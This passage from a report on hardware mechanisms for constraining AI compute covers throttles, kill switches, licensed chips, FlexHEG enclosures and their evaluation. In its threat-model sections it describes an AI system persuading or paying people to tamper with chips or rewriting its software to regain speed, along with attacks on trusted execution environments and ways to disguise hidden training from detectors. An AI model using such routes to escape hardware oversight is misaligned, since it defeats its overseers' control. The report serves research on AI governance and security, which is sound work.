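The latency control works best when the chip processes few tokens together, while the other three work best when it processes many. The switch happens between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator could therefore weaken the latency control by answering more users at once, unless the chip also applied another control.

Two controls that each halve a chip's speed would together leave a quarter of it if they acted independently. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent controls would, because both restricted the same bottleneck. But combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory slowed prefill more, because the smaller cache sent more requests to the slower memory.

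Ma and Forzani argue that an AI system could not regain its speed by rewriting its software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the available memory. They do not simulate training, but the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too, since both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications.

The researchers also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed most of them far less than they slowed the language model, although one physics simulation slowed a lot when it had less shared memory. By contrast, switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

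How much a program slows down depends on how it uses memory, whether or not its work is harmful. A scientific program that multiplies large matrices would probably slow down as prefill does.

An 80 per cent cut in speed also only makes a job take five times as long. The delay helps only if somebody investigates and stops the job before it finishes, or if the result is no longer useful by then.

### Who operates the switch

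An attacker who blocks the licences for one of Petrie's chips makes it stop, but blocking the command to one of Ma and Forzani's chips leaves it running at full speed. A designer could combine the two designs by making a chip slow down when its licence runs out. A mistake by the authoriser would then delay a hospital's work without stopping it, but a prohibited job could still finish.

Ma and Forzani leave detection to others but mention two possible triggers for their memory controls. A circuit on the chip might classify the model's behaviour, which would require advances in understanding how models work internally. A trusted authority could also send a signed command, which the chip would verify much as Petrie's blocks verify a licence. In both cases, the trigger would determine what the controls slow.

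A bipartisan US bill described by James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a model that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day. Carrying out such an order through the chips would require knowing which ones were running the model. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials would need to find the source of an incident, choose the least disruptive switch that would stop it, and contact whoever controlled that switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when this would be justified.

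Petrie's design would also need the support of accelerator makers, and NVIDIA, the largest, is opposed. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use NVIDIA GPUs. It objects in particular to hard-coded controls with a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks avoid a single point of failure inside the chip, but they all depend on the authoriser's keys. Anyone who stole those keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie would keep backups and require several parties to approve each use of the keys.

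Other companies may be more willing to build such controls. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in future AI hardware. He said that current safety software is designed on the assumption that people can always shut the system down, and that as a hardware engineer he wanted to make sure they can.

Even with the manufacturers' support, licensed chips would take years to become common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of four years for widespread deployment, not counting the time needed to develop them. Until then, anyone refused a licence could use an older chip that does not require one.

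## Keeping the constraint in place on a chip someone else owns

Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the circuits of their GPU, and El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. Both choices are reasonable if the only threat is an AI system, which can do nothing to a chip except send it instructions, but much less so if the threat is the chip's owner, who can physically tamper with it.

### Who might try to remove it

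A designer has to consider at least four parties:

| Party | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| An AI system running on the chip | The software on the machine, perhaps all of it, and any network the machine is connected to |
| A user, such as a cloud customer | Their own programs and data, and whatever settings the cloud company offers |
| The chip's owner | Firmware, power, cables and the chip itself, for as long as the owner likes |
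| A state | Everything an owner can reach, plus laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits, and authority over companies and their staff |

An AI system could also persuade or pay somebody to tamper with the chip. An owner may not need to open the hardware to do so. Cryptocurrency miners defeated NVIDIA's limiter on their own graphics cards with software alone.

The number of chips an attacker needs to compromise matters as much as the attacker's skill. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that breaking rules on developing AI would require compromising many chips. Breaking rules on how people use or adapt a finished model might take only a few, and stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take one. A poisoner also needs only one chip to run the toxicity predictor.

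It also matters whether the attacker minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert attackers, who want to avoid detection, from overt ones, who do not care. A company that could lose its supply of chips would probably be covert. A government that had decided to abandon a treaty would be overt.

### The FlexHEG design

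The most detailed plan for resisting a hostile owner is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a demanding standard: there should be no feasible way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently ruining the device. A three-part report for ARIA, a British government research funder, developed the idea in 2025. In the first part, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, outline a device that would work like this:

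1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator and its memory in an enclosure, together with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, or through a component that it controls.
3. The guarantee processor compares the work with rules in its firmware.
4. If the work complies, the guarantee processor can sign a certificate, for example that a training run stayed below some limit. If not, it can block the work.
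5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator. This circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

A limit on total computation requires identifying which chips are working on the same job. Petrie and Aarne would do this by encrypting the traffic between chips. The operator first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates a temporary key and sends it only to the chips on that list, so no other chip can read the data. The guarantee processors can therefore identify which chips are working together and add up their operations.

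Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips and perform $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ eight-bit operations a second, so encrypting all that traffic would take

$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, unless a dedicated circuit did the work. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its main memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

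The rules are firmware that authorised parties can update. The hardware gives data no other way in or out and prevents the owner from installing different rules without approval. The proposed rules cover, for example, the total computation in a training run, the chip's location, and whether a model has passed a required test. Even with access to all the data, the guarantee processor could not distinguish a poisoner from a drug company.

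Petrie's scattered security blocks would be harder to disable all at once. But Petrie and Aarne note that spreading security circuits through an accelerator makes them harder for outsiders to audit and harder to transfer to another company's chip. A company can publish the design of a separate guarantee processor without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends starting with existing counters, for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

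### Building the enclosure

A manufacturer could detect a break-in by embedding a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure's walls and continually measuring its electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the accelerator: discharging capacitors through it, permanently switching thousands of tiny antifuses in its circuits, or igniting a little nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat. Only the antifuses have to be part of the accelerator's original design.

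A faulty sensor could destroy a working accelerator. In a data centre with 100,000 devices, one false alarm per device per century would destroy about 1,000 devices a year.

Cooling is another difficulty, because an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and every hole for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. One suggestion is to blow the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. An enclosure around a whole rack of accelerators would be quicker to design, but an attacker who opened it would reach all of them. Engineers also could not open it for repairs, so the manufacturer would have to include spares.

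Banks and others already use sealed security devices built on similar principles. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If they are right, no existing enclosure meets the 2024 memo's standard against a state.

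### The record of trusted execution environments

The trusted execution environment (TEE) is the nearest mass-produced equivalent to a guarantee processor. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data private from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it loaded. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and NVIDIA's H100 has one.

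Petrie and Aarne point out that an attestation can help prove that an approved program ran, but it does not stop the owner from running another program outside the TEE. An attestation is also useful only if nobody can forge it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the history of SGX, Intel's first major TEE, "cautionary", citing a series of flaws including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe.

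In October 2025 academic researchers published three inexpensive attacks that required physical access to a server. Battering RAM, from a team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, used about $50 of equipment to defeat Intel's SGX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000. TEE.fail, also for under $1,000, extended such attacks to newer Intel and AMD servers. It also showed that an attacker could produce false evidence that work was running under the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

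Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre operator and fears only other customers, but a constraint that must hold against the chip's owner has to withstand the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that NVIDIA did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

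Some attacks need no special equipment. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controlled a server break into protected virtual machines using only software. AMD released a fix.

These results show that a chip with a protected area can be secure against its users but cheap for its owner to defeat. They do not establish what it would cost to break a FlexHEG device, because the servers had no protective enclosure.

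### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

Tamper-proof hardware would prevent interference, while tamper-evident hardware only leaves lasting signs of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for the tamper-evident standard by comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals on nuclear equipment. A state can break a seal, but not easily without the inspectors finding out.

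Petrie and Aarne add that tamper-evident enclosures would probably be simpler and quicker to build, since they need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. Even an imperfect seal could be enough if an attacker had to open thousands of devices in a building full of cameras. Suppose that an owner has tampered with a fraction $q$ of its chips, and inspectors examine $s$ chips at random with a test that always recognises tampering. For a large collection of chips, the chance of finding at least one is about

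$$1 - (1-q)^s.$$

A random inspection of 50 chips out of 10,000 has about a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one opened chip if the owner has opened 1,000, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if the owner has opened just one.

Tamper-evident hardware suits a treaty on large training runs, which need many chips and last long enough for inspectors to visit. It would do little to stop a poisoner with one chip, who would have the toxicity scores long before an inspection. It also works only if inspectors have access to the chips and the owner fears the penalty for tampering. Petrie and Aarne accept that a promise about a chip's future use requires a device that disables itself when opened, because an attacker willing to tamper openly would not care about leaving evidence.

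The tamper-evident standard is more realistic, but it only deters prohibited computations. Anyone willing to break the seal can still run them.

### Flaws added before the sale

An enclosure cannot help if someone has already built a flaw into it. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. A flaw in a new kind of enclosure might be even harder to spot, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and less open to mathematical proof.

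One proposal is for rival states to design the enclosure together and justify every choice to one another. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Each state could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. According to the proposal, this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. It would keep either side from secretly permitting a prohibited job, but a fault in either processor could stop permitted jobs.

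A factory could also depart from an honest design. Aarne and Petrie would have international observers at the factory, send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of examining at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

For 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Customers would receive randomly selected chips, so someone who had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it.

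### Keys, updates and older chips

The keys that authorise licences or new rules are as important as the circuits that check them. If somebody stole the private key for Petrie's security blocks, the manufacturer could not change the matching public key in chips already sold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, TEEs have a related problem, because the owner has to replace the hardware if researchers break a cryptographic method built into the circuits.

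FlexHEG avoids some of this by keeping its rules in firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it received an update every three months or so. This would let the authorities correct a badly written rule or respond to a new attack. But anyone who gained control of the update process could replace a good rule with a bad one, and anyone who could hold up the updates could eventually stop every chip. A rule built into fixed circuits avoids both risks but can never be corrected. An ethical rule will probably need correction because people disagree so much about harm, so updatable firmware seems the better choice despite the risks.

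None of this affects chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an old generation of accelerators remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. They suggest adding FlexHEG to some existing machines by replacing the network card, which handles the data passing between servers. An owner could separate this card from the accelerator more easily than a circuit on the chip, so the card would need its own enclosure.

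Aarne and Petrie would also register powerful chips that lack the mechanism and watch for secret stockpiles. They expect consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt and malicious actors could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. These gaps are acceptable if the aim is to control the largest models. But a toxicity predictor can run on a laptop, so an old chip without the mechanism could run one for as long as the chip works.

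### Who should hold the power

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chips. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator said US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology". NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a public statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

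In that statement, NVIDIA denied that its chips contained kill switches or back doors (hidden means of access) and argued that they never should. It rejected a comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature. It also cited the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the US government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws, and in 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while evading the government's access.

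The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip's keys exposed private conversations, whereas a licence key need not reveal any data. But Blaze's discovery is still a warning to supporters of such controls, because a chip's users and owners have the most opportunity to defeat its constraint.

A government whose hospitals and armed forces relied on foreign-controlled chips would have further reason to object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would reject any arrangement that lets one country disable their chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also warn that governments could use poorly designed mechanisms for surveillance. They add that buyers could benefit, because a government that could reliably check how foreign customers used chips might have less need to restrict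 sales.

The usual answer to the fear of foreign control is to share control. Petrie and colleagues say that the power to set a FlexHEG device's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Suppose five governments each hold one key. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If it needs three, no single government can do this, but three together can shut down the chips of the other two. Requiring all five signatures to change the rules protects each government from changes it opposes, but also lets any one of them block an urgent repair.

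Aarne and Petrie propose a fallback set of baseline rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. These rules could protect some uses from both a hostile majority and a single veto, if the governments agreed on them first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and open questions include who would hold the keys and what would happen if a key holder did not respond.

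The US Congress has concentrated on a narrower problem, the smuggling of AI chips to China. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, focuses on tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an early draft of the act avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and postponed other measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

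*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, to verify whether anyone had diverted them. Periodic inspections would count as a mechanism, so a chip could comply without any new circuits. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners could move the evidence first.

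A chip can also answer a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a nearer device. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that this method needs no back door.

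The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

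China objected again in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 9 December, The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included all three, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

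## Judging whether such a constraint has been demonstrated

Foster and NVIDIA's trade association disagree about chip tracking, and it is hard to tell what the technology can do because neither side has published a test. Claims about ethical constraints raise the same problem, and they need stronger evidence because they are more ambitious.

### A review of 20 mechanisms

In April 2026 Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the broadest review so far of which mechanisms are ready. Ansari collected proposals from policy literature from 2022 to 2026, compared them with engineering research, and merged the overlapping ones into 20 mechanisms. The review rates each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a technology proven in use.

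| Rating | TRL | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud companies' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing customers access to a cloud; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Workload classification that withstands evasion; identity checks on customers; location tracking by software; chip registries; attestation with existing protected processors; limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
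| Requires research and development | 2–3 | On-chip metering of computation; attestation of AI workloads; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG certificates; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | 1 | Control of training runs by several parties; on-chip limits on networking |

Some mechanisms appear twice because a simple version is further along than a demanding one. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative.

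The eight deployable entries rely on records, meters, inspectors and laws, and none needs a new circuit. Off-switches and on-chip metering, which would put the limit in the chip, are at TRL 2 or 3, levels that Ansari defines as plausible but without a working prototype. As of April, nobody had fabricated Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG device, or tested either against a physical attack.

On-chip networking limits rank lower still. One version would limit traffic between a chip and any chip outside its approved group to less than one gigabyte a second, so that nobody could assemble a cluster large enough for frontier training. No such chip exists, and Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would stop frontier training but permit scientific computing. The idea may also be becoming less useful, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across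 continents over ordinary internet connections.

None of the 20 mechanisms tests whether a computation is ethical. They check how much computation someone has done, where a chip is, who the customer is, which program ran, or whether somebody approved it. The closest is attestation that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result, but people would have to write the evaluation and decide what counts as passing.

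The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and no panel of experts checked them. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

### Prototypes that could change the ratings

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, or published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Detectors by Rahman and Tajdari, by Gargiulo and Kulp, and by Kimpson have since filled much of that gap. Kimpson's detector wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of five-second samples of a model generating answers, and 0.1 per cent of samples from an idle GPU. But the model had only 168 million weights, and all the recordings came from one GPU. These results support the near-term rating for classification that withstands evasion, but they don't yet justify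 a higher one.

Ansari also noted that the protected mode on NVIDIA's GPUs did not cover jobs spread over several chips. A developer post from NVIDIA describes a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them. That release removed encryption on the links between the GPUs to improve performance, but FlexHEG would depend on encrypting that traffic. Eight chips are also far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

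The main advance in off-switches is a Princeton thesis by one of the memory throttle's designers. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that disables or slows a GPU when a monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte encrypted message. The module watches data on its way to memory, checks each message with a secret key stored on the chip, and rejects repeated messages. Forzani wrote the circuit in a form that design software can turn into gates and verified it on two small GPU designs. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly one microsecond at the A100's speed, and the cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

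Forzani also tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences whose meanings encode the data. Software could spot the sentences because their wording was statistically unusual, and the program that decoded them had a recognisable pattern of activity. A more fundamental weakness is that one small module gives an attacker a single target, which Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to avoid. Nobody has fabricated the module, so off-switches still belong in the research and development tier.

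A higher rating is easier to justify for El-Hadedy's gate because it has controlled a real accelerator in a laboratory. That would normally put it at about TRL 4, provided that nobody with physical access attacks it.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, written in early 2026, reports a successful demonstration of an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, but found no active projects.

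### The designs compared

| Design | What it tests | Who supplies the verdict | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone startup check | Whether Apple signed the software | Apple | Working chip |
| NVIDIA's mining limiter | Whether a card is mining Ethereum | NVIDIA, through its driver and firmware | Working product, which miners defeated with software |
| Taalas HC1 | Nothing, because it can run only one model | Taalas, when it chooses the model | Working chip |
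| NVIDIA Sentry | Whether an agent may use a model, tool or piece of data | Whoever writes the policies | Working product, in software |
| El-Hadedy's gate | Whether an authority approved this exact job | The authority | Working prototype on a reconfigurable chip |
| Kimpson's detector | Whether a GPU's current matches its declared work | The inspector who recorded that work | Experiment on a working GPU; it raises alarms but blocks nothing |
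| Forzani's kill switch | Whether a shutdown message is genuine | A monitor outside the chip | Circuit design, verified before manufacture |
| Ma and Forzani's throttle | Nothing, because it obeys a command | An outside authority or a future classifier | Simulation |
| Petrie's security blocks | Whether each block has a valid licence | The authoriser | Circuit design |
| FlexHEG | Whether work complies with rules in firmware | Whoever controls the rules | Design, with an early prototype |
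| CNAS security module | Whether the firmware and licence are valid | The manufacturer or a regulator | Idea |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU | Whether a program has a valid proof | The people who write the specification | Idea |
| Goukassian's Ternary Moral Logic | Whether an action is ethically acceptable | Policy software | Idea, with some circuit details |

Only Goukassian's design is meant to apply an ethical test, and it leaves the ethical judgement to software. The working chips check for conditions their makers could define exactly, such as a signature or a published mining algorithm.

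A working chip can also enforce a security rule of this kind. The University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department lists a talk about Sorbet, a fabricated AI accelerator that protects its memory cryptographically. Its designers report that this protection modestly increases energy use and chip area.

### What a convincing demonstration would contain

To show that a chip enforces an ethical rule, its designers would have to publish the rule, fabricate the chip, and let outsiders choose the test jobs. They would also have to report how often the chip runs prohibited jobs and how often it blocks permitted ones, invite attacks, and measure the overhead that enforcement adds.

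Whoever tests the chip should publish the definition of "prohibited" before the test. Otherwise they could look at which jobs the chip blocked and adjust the definition to fit.

The demonstration has to use a real chip because a simulation cannot reveal a manufacturing fault or a circuit that somebody added at the factory. A simulation also shows little about what happens when an attacker cuts into the package or disturbs the voltage. A reconfigurable chip is a good intermediate step for testing the logic, but it leaves most of those physical questions unanswered.

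Outsiders should choose the jobs because designers can make a test too easy without meaning to. If all the prohibited jobs were weapons simulations and all the permitted ones were chatbots, a chip that merely detected double-precision arithmetic could get a perfect score. The testers should include permitted jobs that closely resemble prohibited ones, such as a weather simulation that uses the same kind of arithmetic as the weapons simulations. They should also include jobs from the drug company and the poisoner, and count it as an error if the chip treats the two alike.

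Several people should also label each job independently. If careful judges disagree about one job in 20, no test can establish an error rate of one in a million for the whole collection, because 5 per cent of the jobs have no agreed right answer.

It matters to report both how often a chip allows prohibited jobs and how often it refuses permitted ones, because a chip that refuses everything never allows a prohibited job. El-Hadedy reported both rates for the gate, which made no errors of either kind, but the gate's rule was exact and El-Hadedy chose the attacks.

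Attackers in a hostile test should have the full design, their own chips, plenty of time and a reward for success. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. Kimpson tested the detector against five kinds of disguise, but not against an operator who studies the detector and keeps changing the disguise until it works.

Testers also need to check that the mechanism is still working during the test, because a broken detector can stay as silent as a working one monitoring a chip that runs only permitted jobs. Kimpson's detector learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and sets its alarm threshold from another. When Kimpson left recordings of the idle GPU out of the first set but kept them in the second, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms,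 so the fault wasn't obvious. A test on undisguised training exposed it, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17 per cent of that training, while the correctly prepared one flagged 100 per cent. Adding known prohibited jobs throughout a trial would catch many failures of this kind, although it would not have exposed the detector that Kimpson corrupted with 18 samples of training.

Finally, the designers should measure how much the constraint slows the chip and how much area it takes up with all its defences in place. Earlier estimates can be too low. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each security block, but Ansari considers that tight once engineers add circuits to detect glitches and to stop attackers from learning secrets from power use.

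### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose that a chip wrongly runs a prohibited job with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it refuses $n$ prohibited jobs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record is strong evidence that the failure rate is lower than $p$. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is therefore the value of $p$ for which

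$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kimpson's detector caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, which supports a miss rate below 3/188, or about 1.6 per cent. To support a failure rate below one in a million, testers would have to show that a chip blocked about three million prohibited jobs without a failure. If it failed once, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

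At five seconds each, three million trials would take one chip about 174 days, or 100 chips less than two days. Finding three million different prohibited jobs and getting people to agree on how to label them would be much harder. Running the same job three million times would show only that the chip handles that job reliably.

The same formula applies to mistaken refusals. In the earlier example with one prohibited job in 1,000, the chip could stop at most about one permitted job in 1,050, and a test would need about 3,150 permitted jobs with no mistaken refusal to support that rate.

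These limits apply only to the kind of job tested. All 188 of Kimpson's episodes came from one GPU on one day and used the same disguise, alternating training with inference, so they don't measure the miss rate for any other disguise. The episodes may also not be fully independent, in which case even the 1.6 per cent limit is too low.

A low failure rate is good evidence about accidental violations but much weaker evidence about deliberate ones. If one job in a million gets through, an attacker who finds that job can run it every day. A proof can help because it covers every input. El-Hadedy's proof that the gate never releases a job without a valid approval is stronger evidence that the gate will stop an attacker than the successful refusals in the experiment, as long as the real circuit matches the design.

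### Why nobody has demonstrated one

The most basic reason is that nobody has written a rule to test, and even a laboratory with unlimited money could not build a circuit to enforce an unwritten rule.

Even if people agreed on a rule, the chip would still need a signal that distinguishes a poisoner from a drug company, and nobody has found one.

Developing a secure chip is also slow and expensive. In I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*, Serge Leef of DARPA, the US military's research agency, said that designing a modern chip could take six to nine months and that securing the same design took twice as long. CHERI is a Cambridge-led project to build memory protection into processors. After twelve years of work on designs, reconfigurable chips and software, it still needed a large-scale test in high-performance silicon, according to Light Blue Touchpaper,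 a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

However, cost does not explain why there has been no small demonstration. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which people used language models to help design chips. Eleven small designs passed the final checks before fabrication, including two by students. One of the best was an encryption circuit of about 0.15 square millimetres, attached to a simple processor. A team with a precise rule could probably put a refusal circuit on a chip of this size, although that would not show whether the circuit worked on a large accelerator.

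Chipmakers have little commercial reason to pay for such work. A customer gains nothing from a chip that may refuse a job, and NVIDIA compares a hard-wired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chipmaker could enforce its own terms of service, for example by stopping customers from training AI on cheap gaming cards. NVIDIA's mining limiter had a similar purpose. CNAS suggests that the US government could promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they added specified security features. But these incentives would reward licensing and monitoring, so a company would need some other reason to enforce an ethical rule against its own customers.

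Research funding has been small. Forecasting AI Futures reports about $4 million in funding for FlexHEG projects in November 2024, roughly 2 per cent of Liu and colleagues' estimate of the cost of producing their fixed-model chips. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls for more people with networking, hardware and security backgrounds to work on devices that monitor a data centre's traffic. Some of this research would be cheap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, and expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

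More money and better incentives could therefore produce licensed chips and tamper-evident enclosures within a few years, but they would do much less to supply the missing rule and detector. Nobody has demonstrated an ethical constraint mainly because engineers cannot start on the circuit without these two things.

### How long development and deployment would take

Adding CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development to the four years that Ansari cites for widespread deployment gives a total of

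$$1.5 + 4 = 5.5 \text{ years} \qquad \text{to} \qquad 4 + 4 = 8 \text{ years},$$

which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+ years". If the leading chipmakers started in January 2027, licensed chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

That schedule leaves little time. The plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which lets a handful of governments require the mechanism everywhere. Ansari thinks this advantage could disappear by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones, as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models on scattered chips.

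Forecasting AI Futures is less optimistic about the strongest protection, fully tamper-proof hardware. It interprets the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years for this, subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, for a total of 6 to 12 years from early 2026. Tamper-evident devices fitted to existing machines might take three to eight years. Both ranges assume substantial funding and cooperation from chipmakers, neither of which exists yet.

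AI could shorten the design work, as the student chips suggest, but owners would still have to replace or modify their hardware. These estimates are all for chips that enforce licences or measurable limits. They don't include the time needed to write an ethical rule or find a signal that carries it.
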